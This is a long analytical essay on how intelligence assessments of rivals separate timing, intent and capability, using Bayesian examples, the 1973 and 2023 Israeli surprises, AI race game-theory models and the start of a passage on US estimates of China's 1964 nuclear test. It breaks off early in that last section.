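# When the warning is right and the capability estimate is wrong: judging rivals' strength in war, weapons programmes and AI

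## The separate parts of an intelligence assessment

In the winter of 2021–22 American and British intelligence services correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, but many of the same officials expected the Russian army to fight much better than it did. An intelligence assessment is a judgement about a foreign state or armed group, made from incomplete evidence for someone who has to decide what to do. Analysts answer several questions in each assessment, and they can get some right and others wrong. The answers tend to arrive in one document with one headline, and people afterwards call the whole assessment right or wrong.

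An assessment of a possible military attack has at least six parts: whether it will come, when, where, by what methods, with how much force, and how well the attacker will use that force. A timing estimate covers when the attack will come. A capability estimate covers what the rival is able to do, including both how much force it has and how skilfully it can use it. Intent is what the rival has decided or wishes to do. Stech (1980), in *Political and Military Intention Estimation*, argued for defining intent separately from motives, goals and capabilities. Egypt's goal of recovering the Sinai peninsula was public for years before 1973, but its intention to cross the Suez Canal that October was secret. Warning is intelligence about a coming threat that reaches a decision-maker in time to act on it.

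If an analyst has an independent 80% chance of getting each of the six answers right, the analyst will get all six right about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power) and will almost never get all six wrong, so roughly three assessments in four will be mixed. Real answers are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it is a reason not to be surprised by an assessment that is only partly right.

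### Which evidence answers which question

The best evidence for the date of an attack is the order to launch it, either intercepted or passed on by somebody with access to it. Failing that, analysts watch preparations. Grabo, who spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, lists what they look for in her 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*: whether the adversary is mobilising, whether units have left their home stations, how far supplies have built up, and whether the army is requisitioning transport. Batchelder (2022), in *Introducing the Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique*, makes a related distinction between static and dynamic capability. An armoured brigade is static while parked in its garrison and dynamic once it drives towards a border, and that movement is evidence of intent. Its crews and training have not changed, though, so an observer learns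 a good deal from the movement about whether and when the brigade will attack, but very little about how it will fight.

Grabo considers the timing of an attack one of the hardest things to predict, because the most visible deployments may finish well before the supplies are in place, and because weather, late units, diplomacy or indecision can delay an army that looks ready. Predicting the date correctly probably depends more on access to the rival's decisions than on watching its forces.

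Analysts count an adversary's forces by building an order of battle, a list of units with their strength, equipment and location. Photographs, intercepted signals and other technical collection help them do this. Grabo credits such collection with much better information on deployments, but warns that history contains many gross misjudgements of what an adversary's forces could do.

Analysts have little direct evidence of a rival's morale and skill in peacetime, so they rely on how it performed in the last war. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996), a study by an Israeli colonel, describes how Israel judged the Arab armies before the 1973 war partly by their poor performance between 1967 and 1970. Past performance is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't reflect what the rival has learned since.

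A capability holds only for a stated set of circumstances, as Harold Kehm argued in the 1950s in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal. He was answering a colleague who wanted to separate "gross" capabilities from "net" ones, which allow for opposition. The Soviet ability to start a small war in Thailand, for example, depended on whether Thailand's neighbours and allies supported it. An intelligence officer could estimate how many bombers and divisions the Soviet Union would have by 1959 while knowing little about American plans. But to say where the Soviets could use them, and with what chance of success, he also had to know what opposition they would meet. Kehm wanted intelligence officers and planners to war-game the question together. A comparison of how two sides' forces would interact is now called a net assessment.

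### Four combinations, and the war of 1973

Reducing the six questions to two, timing and capability, gives four possible results.

| | Capability estimate right | Capability estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing estimate right** | Midway, June 1942: American codebreakers had the date, the target and a nearly correct count of Japanese carriers | Ukraine, February 2022: the warning of invasion was right, the expectation of Russian performance was not |
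| **Timing estimate wrong** | Israel, October 1973: analysts knew most of the Arab forces and weapons, and thought war unlikely | Gaza border, October 2023: Israel expected neither the attack nor its scale |

The top right-hand cell contains the partly correct assessment that matters most here. The German airborne attack on Crete in 1941 and China's first nuclear test in 1964 belong near it, though both cases have complications.

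Israel in 1973 is the standard reverse case. Israeli analysts watched Egypt and Syria prepare for their attack of 6 October, but interpreted the preparations through what people later called "the concept", which Brookings' *The Fog of Certainty* defines as the belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. According to Chorev, Israeli intelligence thought during 1973 that the Arabs could not carry out their threats until some time in 1975, and on 17 September its director told the General Staff that Israeli air superiority meant they could not go to war. President Sadat had meanwhile decided on a limited attack, under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, to force a political settlement, which did not require him to defeat Israel. Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, concluded more generally that a decision to go to war need not depend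 on relative capabilities when the political gain matters more than victory.

The details make the symmetry somewhat less exact. Israel knew that Egypt and Syria had Soviet anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles, but Chorev reports that it did not foresee how they would use them or what the weapons would do in combat. Israeli intelligence also did not know that Egypt had changed its doctrine. Israel therefore had the quantities about right but misjudged the methods and the skill. Because Israeli analysts thought Egypt could not win, they discounted the evidence that it meant to fight, so misjudging what Egypt's forces could achieve led them to misjudge when those forces would attack.

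After the Yom Kippur War, Eli Zeira, who had headed military intelligence, argued that his service had reported Arab capabilities and readiness accurately, and that this should have been enough for mobilising the reserves. He had a case on the count of forces. But Hacohen, in The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), argues that a warning must cover the war's strategic logic and its likely nature and methods, as well as whether and when it will come. He holds the General Staff and the politicians responsible along with the analysts. The continuing argument over blame, which Oren (2022) describes in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, is partly about which question the analysts had to answer.

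Hamas's attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023 shows how heavily a capability estimate can depend on the conditions it assumes. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, cites reports that Israeli intelligence had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier. Days before the attack, Israeli intelligence judged that Hamas could breach the barrier in no more than a few places. About 4,000 raiders came through in more than 30. Wirtz considers the Israeli view of the military balance accurate, but officials had assumed that Hamas would be fighting an alert Israeli army, and on the day the army was not alert. He connects this to Handel's "risk paradox", in which a very risky operation looks so implausible to the stronger side that it neglects to prepare, which makes the operation less risky. If that is right, a capability estimate that is correct when the defender expects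 an attack can become badly wrong if the defender relies on it to stand down.

### Signals, noise and kinds of surprise

The modern study of these failures starts with Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Wohlstetter asked why the United States missed the Japanese attack when it had so much information pointing towards war. She distinguished signals, the evidence that bears on what the enemy is going to do, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading material around it. Some signals got lost among others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. At the end, Washington lacked three separate things: the date, the targets and a sound estimate of how desperate and daring Japan had become.

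In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling attributed the danger more to "a poverty of expectations" than to unskilful reading of the signs. He also allowed for bad luck and for real novelty on the enemy's side, in a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). Novelty is a particular problem for capability estimates, because a spy can report the date of an attack without understanding the weapon, but nobody can look for a weapon or tactic they have not thought of.

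Later writers divided surprise into parts. Ephraim Kam, as Chorev summarises him, finds three elements in a surprise attack: the act contradicts what the victim expected, the advance warning fails, and the victim is not ready. Handel's list, also in Chorev, is close to the six questions above. It covers timing, place, speed of movement, new technology, new doctrine, and the political and military aims of the war. The list implies that a defender who knows the day of an attack can still be seriously surprised. Grabo gives the example of the Normandy landings of 1944, where the Allies achieved tactical surprise although the Germans were ready for an invasion.

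Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), made the best-known case that intelligence failures are inevitable. He argues that evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each disaster fade. He distinguishes major failures in attack warning, in operational evaluation (judging how military operations are going) and in intelligence for strategic planning. In all three, he blames the psychology of leaders more than analysts who overlooked data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He considers the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis and appointed devil's advocates, either impractical or a source of new problems. Worst-case analysis, for example, makes a missed attack less likely partly by raising estimates of the rival's strength.

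The Forge, an Australian defence publication, calls this the orthodox school, counts Handel and Wirtz in it, and contrasts it with revisionists. Grabo does not accept the pessimism either. She points out that in nearly every warning failure there were significant indications, which somebody had read correctly without getting a proper hearing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she also says that opinion in a crisis usually ranges from "quite likely" to "quite unlikely". Someone will therefore be right whatever happens, and it is hard to know beforehand who.

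### What counts as accurate

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that Western agencies had done their job and that their assessments of Russian intentions were largely correct. That was a fair judgement of their work on Russia's intent and troop build-up, but nobody could yet judge their expectations of how the troops would fight. Calling an assessment right is useful only if one specifies which part was right and how confident the analysts had been in it.

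Calibration is the match between an analyst's stated confidence and the results. If a well-calibrated analyst gives 70% to each of a large number of claims, about 70% of them prove true. A single case can hardly test this. Even with ten independent claims at 70%, a perfectly calibrated analyst will get anywhere from five to nine right about 92% of the time. Testing calibration also requires numerical estimates, and intelligence services have often preferred words. Grabo reports that terms such as "probably" and "it is likely" mean quite different odds to different people, even to colleagues who have discussed the same evidence at length, and that proposals to fix "probable" at, say, 60 to 90% have met resistance.

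A low probability does not rule an event out, either. Grabo thinks that if a judgement in early December 1941 had given even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy would probably have dispersed the fleet. Many people would have called that judgement wrong after the attack, but it would have been useful and possibly well calibrated.

A forecast of a date can be graded for accuracy only if it gives a window and a probability, such as an 80% chance that the attack begins between the 10th and the 25th of the month. The warning in *The Washington Post* in December 2021 that Russia might attack "as soon as early-2022" set only an earliest date, so a later invasion would not have contradicted it. The grader also has to decide whether the claim concerns the plan or the event. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, and Grabo notes that the early warnings were valid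 when their sources gave them. Those warnings described the plan correctly, but the attacks did not happen when predicted, and by May 1940 this had led the French and the Dutch to disbelieve the last warning.

Lead time is another part of an assessment. Israel's plans in 1973 assumed more than 48 hours' notice. By the morning of 6 October its leaders knew that war was coming that day. Their final estimate of the timing was correct, but it came far too late for an orderly call-up. Waiting for more evidence makes a warning more accurate but leaves less time to act on it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises: Pearl Harbor Revisited* returns to Wohlstetter's case and models this choice between alerting the decision-maker now and waiting until more is known.

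An analyst estimating a quantity first has to say what is being counted. Soldiers on the rolls, soldiers near the border and soldiers fit to fight are three different numbers. After that, the size of the error matters more than whether the estimate was simply right or wrong. If an analyst says 200 missiles and later records show 100, the estimate was too high by a factor of two. An interval estimate, which gives a range and the probability that the true value lies inside it, also shows how confident the analyst was. In this example, a range of 80 to 250 missiles at 80% would have contained the true value. A range of zero to 1,000 would have contained it too, but would have been too wide to be useful, so a grader has to consider the width of the ranges as well as how often they contain the true value.

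Skill is the hardest part to grade, because the judgement "a capable army" is consistent with almost any result. The analyst has to restate it as a forecast of something observable, with conditions, such as a 70% chance that the attacker takes a named city within two weeks against a defender who has mobilised and is receiving foreign weapons. If the defender turns out not to have mobilised, the forecast has not failed, because its condition was not met, but the analyst still has to account for the war that happened.

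## What theory says a correct date should change

An intelligence service has correctly predicted when a rival would act, and it also has an estimate of the rival's strength that nobody can check yet. The correct date should raise confidence in that estimate mainly if the evidence behind the date would have looked different had the rival been weaker or stronger, but often it would have looked the same.

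### Evidence that depends on strength

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

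In an invented example, an analyst wants to know whether a rival has enough fissile material for a nuclear weapon. She starts with a probability of 0.2, which means odds of 0.25. Satellite photographs then show costly preparations at a test site. She estimates the probability of seeing such preparations at 0.8 if the rival has the material and 0.1 if it doesn't, since few governments would spend the money with nothing to test. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is a probability of 0.67.

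The result depends heavily on the 0.1, which is probably the number she knows least about. A government might prepare the site early because it expects the material next year, or because it wants to look further ahead than it is. If the right figure is 0.3, the posterior falls to 0.40. American analysts had to make this kind of judgement about China in 1964. An empty test site, which has a probability of 0.2 if the rival has the material and 0.9 if it does not, would have lowered her estimate from 0.2 to about 0.05.

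Even strong evidence that a capability exists may not show how large it is. Suppose the analyst's initial probability of 0.2 consisted of 0.15 that the rival had enough material for one weapon and 0.05 that it had enough for ten. She thinks a rival with either stock would prepare a test with probability 0.8. After seeing the photographs, she raises the two probabilities to 0.50 and 0.17, but one weapon is still three times as probable as ten.

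Suppose she gets a leaked schedule instead of the photographs. The political leadership chose its October test date to suit an anniversary, and the planning office wrote it down before anybody knew how much material there would be. The schedule would be the same whether or not the rival had the material, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the rival has the material stays at 0.2. This holds even if the schedule is genuine and the October date is correct.

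If the rival explodes a device in October, as predicted, the analyst learns from the explosion that it had enough material for at least one. She would have learned just as much from an explosion in a month that nobody had predicted.

Real documents are rarely perfectly neutral. A government that has the material may be somewhat more likely to write down a firm date, say with probability 0.6, against 0.4 for a government that doesn't. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the analyst's probability from 0.2 to 0.27. She also has to count each piece of evidence only once. If a second agency reports the test preparations from the same photographs and she multiplies her odds by 8 again, she will reach 0.94 without learning anything new.

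How much a correct date tells us about a rival's capability depends on how the analysts arrived at it. If they predicted October because they had calculated that the rival's plant would produce enough material by then, a test in October supports their calculation, including the output they assumed for the plant. The support is limited, because a plant that started earlier and ran more slowly could have reached the same total in the same month. If they had predicted October from an intercepted order, the test would have confirmed the intercept but left the plant's output as uncertain as before.

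### How far a source's record on dates carries over

A correct date is also some evidence of its source's reliability. If the same source reports on the rival's stockpile, the analyst has to decide whether to trust the stockpile figure more.

One approach is to treat the source's errors about the date and the capability as random numbers and assume they are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a correlation describes the link between them. At a correlation of 0, knowing one error doesn't help in guessing the other, and at 1 it determines the other exactly. If the correlation is 0.3 and the analyst learns the date error, the standard deviation of the capability error (roughly, its typical size) is multiplied by √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954, a reduction of less than 5%.

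Suppose the source puts the stockpile at 100 warheads with a standard deviation of 40, and the correlation between its date and stockpile errors is 0.3. A correct date then lowers the standard deviation to about 38 and leaves the estimate at 100. If the date had been wrong by one standard deviation, the estimate would have moved by 0.3 × 40 = 12 warheads. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a correct date cuts the standard deviation by only 13%, and halving it takes a correlation of 0.87.

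The 0.3 is an assumption, and the right figure depends on why the source makes mistakes. Someone who invents reports for money will get both the date and the stockpile wrong. A railway official who passes on real movement orders may be excellent on dates but repeat barracks gossip about warheads, so his two errors would be almost unrelated.

This calculation assumes the analyst already knows how good the source is in general. Usually she doesn't, and a correct date is also evidence about that.

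Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all sources like this one have good access and half have poor access. Sources with good access get the date right to within a week 70% of the time, and those with poor access do so 20% of the time. One correct date then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and raises the probability of good access from 0.5 to 0.78. If errors in warhead estimates have a standard deviation of 20 for sources with good access and 60 for those with poor access, the overall standard deviation falls from about 45 to about 33. This is a cut of a quarter, much more than the 5% above.

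This is the best case for letting a correct date raise confidence in a quantity, and it rests on the assumption that a source with good access to dates also has good access to stocks. If the two kinds of access are unrelated, a correct date makes the analyst surer that the source is good on dates but no surer about the size of the stockpile. Five correct dates in a row would multiply the odds that the source is good on dates by about 500, but the analyst would still need a separate reason to think it had seen the stock records.

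The credit also depends on how hard the date was to get right. If the source had named a three-month window, which a well-placed source would hit 95% of the time and a badly placed one 60%, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.6. Selection reduces the credit further. If ten badly placed sources guess independently, each with a 20% chance of success, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be right. There is also a good chance of this if each names a different week. Afterwards people will remember the source that was right, and may want to know what else it reported.

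### Three moderate errors can make a large one

Most capability estimates are made by multiplying several smaller estimates, so errors in those multiply too. For example, what a missile force can do in a war depends on how many missiles it has (number), what share of them work (quality), and what share the crews can launch in time (usability).

Suppose an analyst estimates that a rival has 300 missiles, that 90% of them work, and that the crews can launch 75% of the working ones on the first day. That gives about 200 launches. In fact the rival has 200 missiles, 60% of them work, and the crews can launch half of those, which gives 60 launches. Each of the three estimates was too high by a factor of only 1.5, but together they made the total too high by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Even with a perfect count of the missiles, the total would have been 2.25 times too high. The analyst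 could have predicted the date of the attack correctly with or without that count.

Independent errors partly cancel. If each of the three factors is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and their errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2. It is wrong by a factor of 3.4 only if all three errors go in the same direction. This is more likely if the analyst relies on the rival's own statements for all three figures, or assumes that an army which buys modern equipment also maintains it and trains with it. To judge how large the error could be, the analyst therefore has to check whether the three figures come from separate evidence or from one general impression of the rival.

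Estimates of a country's computing power based on its chip supply have the same structure. In all these cases the product leaves out the opposition, which Kehm wanted analysts to consider.

### The estimate and the hedge

A commander preparing for an attack needs more than the most probable figure, because overestimating and underestimating the threat rarely do equal harm. Suppose the analyst believes the rival has about 100 missiles, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 30. The commander must decide how many interceptors to buy, and each interceptor too few is four times as bad as each one too many.

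Adding one more interceptor to the plan saves 4 units if the rival has enough missiles to make it necessary, and wastes 1 unit if not. The commander should keep adding interceptors until the chance of needing the next one falls to 20%, when the expected saving (0.2 × 4) equals the expected waste (0.8 × 1). This means planning for the 80th percentile, the number of missiles that the rival has an 80% chance of not exceeding, which is about 125 with this distribution. In general, the planning percentile is the loss from underestimating by one missile divided by the sum of the losses from underestimating and overestimating by one, here 4/(4 + 1).

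The 125 is a decision about how much to insure. Other officials will weigh the two errors differently, so the analyst should still report the whole distribution, with a median of 100 and an 80% chance that the true number lies between 62 and 138. An overestimate might be the worse mistake for an official deciding how many missiles a treaty should require the rival to dismantle, because the rival could hand over everything it has and still be accused of cheating. If overestimating is four times as bad as underestimating, the right percentile is the 20th, or about 75 missiles. Both officials can find their number in the distribution, but neither can recover the distribution from a report that gives only the 125.

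Worst-case reporting removes the distinction, so the hedge gets counted twice. To be safe, the analyst reports 125 as the estimate. The commander takes 125 for the middle of the range, adds a margin of 25 because underestimating is worse than overestimating, and prepares for 150. That is about the 95th percentile of the original distribution, which would be right if underestimating were about twenty times as bad as overestimating. If a minister between them also adds 25, they end up preparing for 175, which is beyond the 99th percentile, even though each of them acted prudently and nobody chose a total margin that large.

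The same thing can happen inside a single estimate. If an analyst multiplies the 90th-percentile values for the number of missiles, their reliability and the crews' skill, the result is close to the 99th percentile of the product, assuming the three factors are independent and about equally uncertain. A reader will probably think the report contains one cautious assumption, when it contains three.

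Analysts have reasons for reporting the worst case. Busy readers remember one number, and an analyst who underestimates an attacker faces much worse consequences than one who overestimates. But a sentence such as "there is a one in ten chance of more than 138" would draw attention to the danger without changing the central estimate. A padded estimate is also hard to learn from, because when the true number turns out to be 100, nobody can tell whether the analyst misjudged the rival or added a margin on purpose.

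The planning percentile is only as reliable as the distribution it comes from. Records of past forecasts suggest that analysts often give ranges that are too narrow. If the standard deviation should have been 45 instead of 30, the 80th percentile is 138 missiles, and the commander who prepared for 125 is less protected than intended.

A correct date can justify changing the hedge even when the estimate of the rival's strength stays the same. A commander who trusts the date can keep extra crews on duty for three weeks instead of three years, which makes precaution cheaper. If underestimating the rival now does nine times as much harm as overpreparing, the planning level rises from the 80th percentile of the estimate to the 90th, or from 125 missiles to 138.

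*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains an institutional version of this problem. It proposes how the US government might run a single programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. For accidents, the proposal would separate the team that estimates the probability of catastrophe from the people who manage the risk. For foreign rivals, one division would both track their progress in AI and prepare the responses to it. Keeping those jobs together has obvious practical advantages, but it also makes it easier for the need to hedge against rivals' progress to influence the estimate of that progress.

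### When the rival reacts

So far we have treated the rival's strength as a fixed fact, but if the rival responds to what others know about it, better information can do harm. Someone deciding alone can always ignore accurate information, so it shouldn't leave her worse off on average. In a contest, her rival may not believe that she will ignore it. Schelling made this point in 1960, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives a recent example. An AI system trying to help a defender knows the defender's situation and cannot credibly promise to keep quiet about it. The attacker adjusts to what the system discloses, and the defender ends up worse off than without the system.

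The best-known model of this kind for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. So a team that wins with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

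A team gets 1 if it wins without causing a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as the team's own. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. At μ = 2, the whole range of skill is worth twice as much as giving up every precaution. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

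Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. Teams know no one's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own (the private case); or every team knows every team's (the public case). An intelligence service that correctly estimates a rival's capability moves its side from the private case towards the public one, so these are the two to compare. For two teams, the formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

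| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The table only partly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more the teams know. Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases, but with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, going from private to public knowledge lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues note later in the paper that public information can be safer than private information if both enmity and the weight of capability are low.

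The reason lies in which teams take risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners because they expect to be behind. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rarer as the range of capability grows. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, because the second-placed team would have to cut its own precautions so far to win that it prefers to lose. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6 and so a 40% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, at least when capability varies a lot.

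It isn't realistic that the most capable team always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier model but adds luck. The two states still have a random capability up to a maximum, give up performance for safety, and share any disaster equally. A higher score now only raises the probability of winning, by an amount that depends on a number called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 in performance wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

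Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners gives a bigger increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether knowing a rival's capability is dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind or far ahead has a little less reason to cut corners, which lowers the risk. If it learns that the race is close, it may drop its precautions to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a side with a lead of 0.2 would win about 77% of the time. Below that, each side is safer if both know each other's capabilities.

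This qualifies the earlier warning about too much information, and it probably matters for most real programmes because research success involves a lot of luck. But nobody can observe decisiveness directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments will believe decisiveness is high when they expect fast and certain progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long its bombs would take, and American spending rose sharply.

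If that is right, a timing estimate alone can make a race more dangerous. A government that is correctly told its rival will have a working system within a year may conclude that small advantages now decide the outcome, and cut its own precautions, even though it knows no more than before about how good the rival's system will be.

### What the race models omit

Neither model includes a mistaken capability estimate, so neither describes an intelligence service that confidently believes something false about its rival. In the public case, a state knows its rival's strength. In the private case it doesn't, but it knows the true range of possible values and how likely each one is.

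Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with a history that contains this kind of mistake. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By the time the United States learned otherwise in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They treat this as a case of private information and a large gap, in which the side that thinks it is behind takes more risk. The case fits somewhat awkwardly, because the Air Force had a specific wrong estimate, while the model assumes a range that reflects the real uncertainty. The United States also responded mostly by building a great many missiles, and the paper distinguishes between races to accumulate existing weapons and races to create a dangerous new one. The atomic bomb is a better match, because the fear that Germany might get there first pushed the United States to go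 faster with a technology that some of its physicists thought might be catastrophic. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

The Soviet satellite Sputnik is their example of a close race that became public. Before its launch in October 1957, the American government had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite. The United States put its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret in the 1970s and 1980s, is their example of a small gap that stayed hidden and set off no race. These cases illustrate the argument but can't test it, because the writers chose all four cases to fit their four categories.

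Applying the leader's rule from *Racing to the Precipice* to a wrong estimate goes beyond the model, but it gives some idea of what mistakes would do. If enmity stays at 1 and a leader who is really 0.6 ahead overestimates its rival and thinks the lead is 0.3, it will choose a safety level of 0.3 and run a 70% chance of disaster, when it could have won with a 40% chance. If the lead is really 0.3 and the leader underestimates its rival and thinks the lead is 0.6, it will choose a safety level of 0.6, and a rival who knows this can win with a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, the same as if the leader had known the truth, but the rival wins. In this example, a government that cares more about losing than about disaster has a motive to lean towards overestimating its rivals, and others share the added risk.

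The effect of a gap also depends on how hostile the two sides are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the competitor that is behind will hold off from using a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. So even with a perfect estimate of the gap, a government would also need a good estimate of how much the rival would sacrifice to avoid losing before it could tell whether to be reassured.

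Another simplification is to treat capability as a single number on a scale that both sides share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems, reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead, and each enter a confrontation expecting to win, which a model can't represent if it assumes they agree on the number.

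Emery-Xu and colleagues list several other omissions from their model. States cannot choose to reveal what they have or spy on each other, decisiveness is common knowledge and never changes, there are no agreements, and budgets are fixed, so no state can decide to stay out of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that the assumption of fixed budgets matters. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes a disaster more or less likely depends on the size of the market.

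The two race models also have only one round, so neither side can respond when the other slows down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which they can. Two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows with the leader's progress. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out. If firms detect a stop immediately, that equilibrium no longer exists, provided that the danger at some point outweighs the gain from continuing.

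The useful information here is about the rival's decisions, which is closer to intent and timing than to capability. But it doesn't always help, because faster detection also reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see whether the other will stop first. When the firms trust each other's rationality only moderately, a small improvement in detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early, and a larger improvement can restore it.

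In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for companies to slow the development of frontier AI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two companies would do this out of self-interest. They find that it becomes harder if a company's internal models stay hidden until release. A longer lag between building and releasing a model lets a company build a bigger lead before its competitor can respond, which makes it more tempting to speed up. The competitor could correctly predict every release date and still not know how large the lead was before each release.

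The theory assumes that people calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

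The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. The evidence on being behind is weak. The effect was just significant in the fullest version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but not when the experimenters left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Players could see the state of the race, so the experiment measured how people respond to a real gap. A government that wrongly believes it is behind might well respond the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

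## Declassified estimates of China's first nuclear test, 1964

In August 1964 American intelligence analysts faced a real version of the test-site problem described above. They had photographs of a nearly finished nuclear test site in western China, but they had reasons to think China lacked the material for a bomb. They concluded that China would probably not test a device before the end of the year. China exploded one on 16 October. By then American officials had changed their minds about the date, but they still expected the device to contain plutonium, when in fact it contained uranium. The US government has since declassified the main estimates, with some deletions, so readers can trace the error from one document to the next.

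A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and engineers separate it chemically. Enriching uranium means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. The usual method in the 1960s was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers that let the lighter isotope through slightly faster. A diffusion plant needs a very large building and a great deal of electricity, so analysts expected to recognise a working one from the air.

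### The estimates of 1962 and 1963

American analysts expected plutonium before they had found any plant in China that could make it. In November 1960 Charles Flowerree of the State Department wrote in *Warsaw Report on Chicom Nuclear Weapons Activities* that the intelligence agencies had re-examined the evidence and still considered 1963 the most likely year for China's first nuclear device.

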